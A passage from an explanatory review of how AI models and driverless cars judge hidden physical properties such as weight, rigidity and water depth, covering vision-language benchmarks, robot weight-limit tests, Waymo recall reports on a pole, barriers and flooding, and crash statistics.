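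| Scenario | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary counterpart, with three examples | 77% |
| Small heavy object, with three examples | 26% |
| Small heavy object, with the physical law also written into the examples | 34% |

Qwen2-VL scored above 90% in nearly all the scenarios with altered laws but 15% here, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is much better evidence of reliance on appearance than the foam and steel scenes, because the models had been told which object was heavier and had seen the result. Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that the models confuse size with mass. The question omits how much heavier the small object is, but the examples make that clear.

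Some commercial models did much better with only two examples each. GPT-4.1 Mini was right 90% of the time and Gemini 2 Flash 87%, but Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was right 33% of the time. So not all such models confuse size with mass.

In the scenarios with altered laws, the models seem to learn from the text of the examples and not from the videos. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from random, unrelated ones, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of model-scenario combinations. When they kept the videos but removed the questions and answers, accuracy fell sharply for almost all models. When they showed the models every frame of the test video, including the collision and its outcome, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. In the scenario where the object keeps its speed, it fell by 14 points on average.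 Like some of the older models on Physion++, these models struggled to report an outcome shown in the video, so we can't tell from their low scores with videos alone whether they failed to infer the new rule or failed to perceive the motion.

Ten people took a harder version of the test. For each scenario, they saw one example video without text and answered one question. Sreekumar and Boddeti report scores above 90% in many scenarios, which means all ten people answered correctly. With only ten answers, the true rate could still be as low as about 74%. People had more trouble when a rule applied only to red objects, even with four examples, and many answered that they didn't have enough information.

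People also followed the examples when the question contradicted them, for instance with the premise that the collision was elastic and the masses equal. A model could reasonably follow the written premise over the video, so part of the gap between people and models may come from how they interpret the instructions.

In one small model, InternVL3-1B, linear probes on the internal activations distinguished examples that followed real physics from those that followed altered physics with over 90% accuracy, although the model often answered wrongly. The model seems to encode the property without using it, as in PokeWorld. But the example answers also differ between real and altered physics, so the probes may have detected differences in the text rather than the motion.

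### Judging weight from a picture

Without motion or examples, a model can judge an object only by its appearance. *PAC Bench*, by Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, tests whether language models know enough about objects to plan a robot's movements. Its questions cover 12 properties, including weight, density and whether a container is sealed, as well as what a person could do with an object and what might prevent it. For weight, the model chooses light, medium or heavy.

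Two annotators looked at each picture and chose a label, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. A model that matches the labels reproduces people's impression of how heavy things are, which is an appearance prior. Nobody weighed the objects, so the labels can't be used to check whether that impression is correct.

The models did poorly even on these terms. On web photographs, always answering "heavy" scores 35.5% for weight. Only 3 of 14 models did better, and the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 40.8%. For density, always answering "high" scores 60.7%, and no model beat that. On pictures taken by a humanoid robot, always answering "light" scores 49.3% for weight, and the best model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached 59.2%.

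Several scores are too low to be explained by ignorance, since guessing would be right about a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.0% for weight on the web photographs and 50.7% on the robot's pictures, and GPT-4.1 scored 4.4% and 43.3%. Refusals or answers in the wrong format are a more likely cause, so the lowest scores are weak evidence of what the models know. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

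In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on about 300 household objects, half of which weigh less than 80 g. They filmed the objects from all sides, weighed nearly all of them on a digital scale, and asked the models for the mass in kilograms. They scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so an exact estimate scores 1 and an estimate of half or double the true mass scores 0.5.

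Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778. An estimate that is off by a factor of about 1.3 scores 0.778, so the newer model's guesses were fairly good. Marking the object with a box raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.806. Adding measured lengths or a picture of the object's inside also helped a little. But an image generator draws that picture from the outside view, so the picture can show only what such objects usually contain.

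The objects in this test are ordinary ones whose looks are a good guide to their weight. A robot uses the estimate to set its grip before touching the object, and an error matters most when looks mislead. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers with friction coefficient μ, each finger has to press with a force of at least mg/(2μ). With μ = 0.5, that is 3.4 N for a full drink can and 25 N for the steel one. A grip set from appearance alone would be about seven times too weak for the steel can, which would slip out. Yokomizo and colleagues note that appearance doesn't determine mass, because objects of the same shape can differ inside.

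### Robots with a weight limit

Some safety tests give the model a limit and check whether it respects it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) includes one in its ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. In a typical instruction, the robot can carry up to 10 kg per arm, must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. The model must then point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift, and it fails if it points to any object that breaks the limit. Other instructions concern the shape of the gripper or the task.

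Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of 164 such combinations of instruction and picture. These rates combine all kinds of limit, and the strongest models had their highest error rates on the shape and type of gripper, so the totals don't measure how well models judge weight. Models did better when they could reason for longer before answering, and Jindal and colleagues improved them further by training them on examples of such reasoning.

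An image generator made the pictures, so the objects in them have no actual weight. Human raters judged which objects looked too heavy, and Jindal and colleagues kept a picture only if at least 80% of the raters agreed that it contained an object over the limit. This makes the labels reliable but removes cases in which weight is hidden, such as a closed box that might hold books or nothing, because raters would disagree about them.

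Newer models follow such limits better. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's latest reasoning model for robots follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. They also announce a benchmark that tests whether a model can judge if an action is physically feasible and ask a person when it is unsure. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this benchmark ASIMOV-Agentic and describes resolving uncertainty as one of its two subjects.

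ReactHuman and the pictures in ASIMOV-2.0 don't include asking for help as an option, though it is the right response to a closed box near the weight limit if the robot can't test the box first. The sorting task in *IMBench* comes closest to testing this situation with real differences in weight, because its three cubes look identical and a robot that sorts them without lifting them gets the order right only one time in six. But all three are light enough to lift safely. A test with a box of books and an identical-looking empty box, with the weight limit set between their weights, would show whether a robot checks the weight before it commits to a lift that could damage its arm.

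## Driverless cars deciding what they may hit

A household robot can nudge or lift an object before it commits to an action, but a driverless car has to judge within seconds, from its sensors alone, whether driving into something in the road would do harm. Public records show some of the ways this judgment fails. In the United States, manufacturers must report safety defects they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has filed several such reports, including one in which part of the defect was a low damage rating for a solid object.

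### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it drove into a wooden utility pole. The crash report filed with NHTSA gives a speed of 8 mph (13 km/h) and no injuries. On 10 June, Waymo recalled the software on all 672 of its driverless cars. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that could together lead to such a collision:

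1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system, which interprets the sensor data, had assigned the pole "a low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

The report therefore supports, with some gaps, the account that the software rated a pole as unlikely to cause damage. Waymo did not define the score, so it could refer to damage to the car, to the object or to people. The company left the field for the cause of the defect blank and described the conditions in general terms. It is a strong inference that the Phoenix pole itself had a low score, because this crash prompted the recall. NHTSA's (2024) summary omits the score and mentions only a failure to avoid poles and similar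 objects.

As a remedy, Waymo updated the software on every car between 29 May and 3 June to improve its response to poles. By 6 June, all the cars also had a corrected map with a hard road edge in front of such poles. Although the map can't help with an object that recently fell onto the road, it is the more robust safeguard for poles, because it keeps a car away from them even if the software misjudges how solid they are.

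*the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's report does not explain this. The post also suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, which fits the third condition, since a wrong rating does no harm until the planned path leads through the object.

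### From a rating to a manoeuvre

Waymo has not explained how its 2024 software used the damage score. *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), Waymo's patent application from 2016, describes one way to make this kind of decision. The software first sets aside objects that need no rating: vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, objects already on the map, objects away from the car's path, and anything about as tall as the bumper. A trained classifier then gives each remaining object a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each of four classes. If a value passes the threshold for its class, the car acts on that classification.

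| Class | Example | Example threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable | Plastic bag | 0.9 | Drive over it |
| Drivable if straddled | Low piece of scrap metal | 0.8 | Pass with it between the wheels |
| Not drivable | Brick | 0.25 | Stop or steer around it |
| Not drivable but likely to move | Squirrel | 0.9 | Slow down, and stop if it stays |

The car needs 90% confidence to drive over an object but only 25% to avoid it. By the expected-cost rule from the pouring example, a 90% threshold is right if a collision is nine times as bad as a needless stop. But the right ratio depends on the traffic. Stopping on an empty street delays the car by a few seconds, while a hard stop in front of a lorry may cause a crash. Ferguson and colleagues also describe a version without fixed thresholds, in which the car brakes more gently the more confident it is that the object is harmless. Slowing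 down gives the sensors more time, and halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter.

This design can't explain the Phoenix crash. A utility pole is far taller than a bumper, so the software would have ruled out hitting it before the pole reached the classifier. The 2024 software evidently rated poles, so it must have worked differently.

The classifier can learn from watching traffic, because an object's label may depend on whether the car or another vehicle drove over it. If a lorry flattens a box, that shows the box was empty, much as a collision shows an object's mass. When the car meets a new box, however, the classifier has only the sensor readings. If the box lies still, the classifier can rate it only by what similar-looking objects turned out to be, and a carton of roof tiles looks the same as an empty one. Wind can help, since a bag that drifts across the lane must be light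 for its size.

### Barriers and flooded roads

Waymo's recall of May 2025 is a weaker case. The company recalled the software of 1,212 cars because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier and cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. The remedy was a software release of 7 November 2024, which the whole fleet had by 26 December, more than four months before the recall.

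Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection. Either problem could occur without the software misjudging the barrier's rigidity. For example, a chain across a driveway is thin and hard to see, and software that misses the chain never estimates its strength. The recall therefore doesn't show that the software mistook a gate for something soft.

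Water depth was at issue in a 2026 recall of Waymo cars. On 20 April, an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The recall covers 3,791 cars, and the report lists no injuries.

Water depth matters because a car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. A 2.2-tonne car with a flat 8 m² underside floats once the water is about 28 cm above the underside, if none leaks in. At half that height, the water carries half the car's weight, and the tyres have only half their grip for braking and steering. A camera image shows the water's surface but not the road beneath it.

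A car may still be able to work out the depth of water on the road. Ferguson and colleagues describe maps that record road elevation. If the water isn't moving, its surface is level, so the greatest depth is the road's height at the water's edge minus its height at the lowest point. Waymo's report does not indicate whether the software attempted this.

The software had detected a possible danger, so the main failure was in how the car responded. Slowing down for an uncertain object ahead is sensible because it gives the car time to look again, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped the cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This avoids the decision about whether to enter the water instead of improving it. NHTSA (2026) listed the final remedy as still under development.

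Waymo's other 2026 recalls did not involve a physical property. One concerned freeway construction zones (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), and two in November concerned closed lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

### How often each error happens

Individual crash reports filed with NHTSA contain more examples of the first error, hitting something that does damage. In December 2024, a Waymo car in Culver City, California, ran into debris at 15 mph, and the debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. Cardboard damaged another car. In April 2026, a car in Atlanta drove into a fallen utility line hanging across the road at 32 mph. No one was injured. The published accounts don't include the software's ratings of the objects, so a car may have misjudged an object or never detected it.

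Waymo's crash statistics limit how often such errors hurt people. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
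| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 |

Driving into a pole, a gate or debris would normally count as a single-vehicle crash. Two single-vehicle crashes of any cause involved injuries, a rate of one per 136 million miles. Errors that only dent the car are more common, but there is no public count of how many come from misjudging an object.

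The second error, braking hard for a bag or an empty box, is harder to count because a car that stops needlessly and is not hit leaves no crash report. Ferguson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that autonomous vehicles often stopped abruptly or swerved for objects they could have driven over, but they gave no figures.

Rear-end collisions offer indirect evidence of needless braking, because sudden braking makes them more likely. They account for about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers. But a car that avoids most other crashes will have a high share of rear-end ones even if it brakes perfectly, and some of them happen while it waits at a red light. The rate per mile is more informative. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half as many as expected from human drivers over the same distance. Even if needless braking had caused all of them, people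 would still have been hurt in rear-end crashes less often than with human drivers.

*Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The smaller second reduction is unsurprising, since the driver behind has much of the control. Waymo's cars may still brake unnecessarily at times, but the 40% figure doesn't show how often.

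### Safer overall, and wrong about some objects

Across all crash types, Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer. Waymo has an interest in the result, since it sells the rides and needs regulators' permission to expand, and it also chose the comparison. It raised the human figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so others can repeat the calculation.

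Independent figures are similar to Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% lower rate of injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

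A system can misjudge some objects and still be much safer overall because such misjudgements cause few of the crashes that hurt people. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, 389 were at intersections. If the cars had been in as many single-vehicle injury crashes as human drivers, 72 instead of 2, their total would have been about 253, still 75% below the human figure. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so a car that is never impaired or distracted can make some mistakes that an attentive driver would not and still be safer than that average.

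An average can hide a dangerous weakness, however, as with the simulated maze filter, which rarely missed a wall but often missed the extra block. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they tend to share weaknesses that would vary among human drivers. In each of its pole, barrier and flood recalls, Waymo put the share of cars with the defect at 100%. The shared software also let Waymo correct the pole defect in all 672 cars within about two weeks of the crash.

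The human figures also exclude freeways, so the 82% is not evidence about freeway driving. In November 2026, California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

### Open models answering driving questions

The recalls show how decisions about unfamiliar objects go wrong on real roads. They are not a test of video foundation models such as V-JEPA 2, because Waymo's reports don't describe the networks that rated the pole or detected the water. The crash statistics also don't show that such a model would drive safely.

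Researchers can test open models directly. In November 2026, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar tested six small open vision-language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters each, on yes-or-no questions about street photographs (*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*). Some questions were about what was visible and others about what the driver should do, such as whether to turn on the headlights. The correct answers came from existing labels on the photographs.

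On the questions about bad weather, the best model, LLaVA-OV, was right 78.3% of the time. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% overall, but PaliGemma did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no. SmolVLM was right on 85.8% of the questions whose answer was no and only 43.8% of those whose answer was yes. On a question such as whether to slow down, that bias toward no would lead a car to miss hazards. Moondream had the opposite bias and would often have taken needless precautions. It was right on 80.2% of questions about night scenes, where precautions are usually correct, but only 36.6% of those about clear days.

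To see whether the models responded to the picture, Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to photographs of clear scenes and asked the same questions again. The models changed their answers 29.2% of the time on average, from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. They take these low rates as a sign that the models rely on habit more than on the image. But fog doesn't change the right answer to every question, and without knowing how many answers should have changed, we can't tell from the average how far the models fell short. The gap between night and clear scenes is therefore better evidence.

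Some of the models also recognised what was in a scene but judged its danger poorly. On junctions, all six correctly answered at least 78% of the questions about visible things, but accuracy on hazards ranged from 34.0% for Moondream to 80.9% for InternVL3. Negated questions, such as whether a driver should *not* stop, were harder still. On the negated weather questions, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank image, models often gave confident driving advice anyway.

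None of the questions is about how rigid, heavy or deep something is. Road grip comes closest to a hidden property. If snow lowers the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.2, a car needs 3.5 times the distance to stop. But a single photograph can't show how quickly other cars slow down, so this test can reveal only whether a model associates snow with slipperiness. It can't show whether a model would infer from the way the car ahead slides that a road that looks wet is icy.
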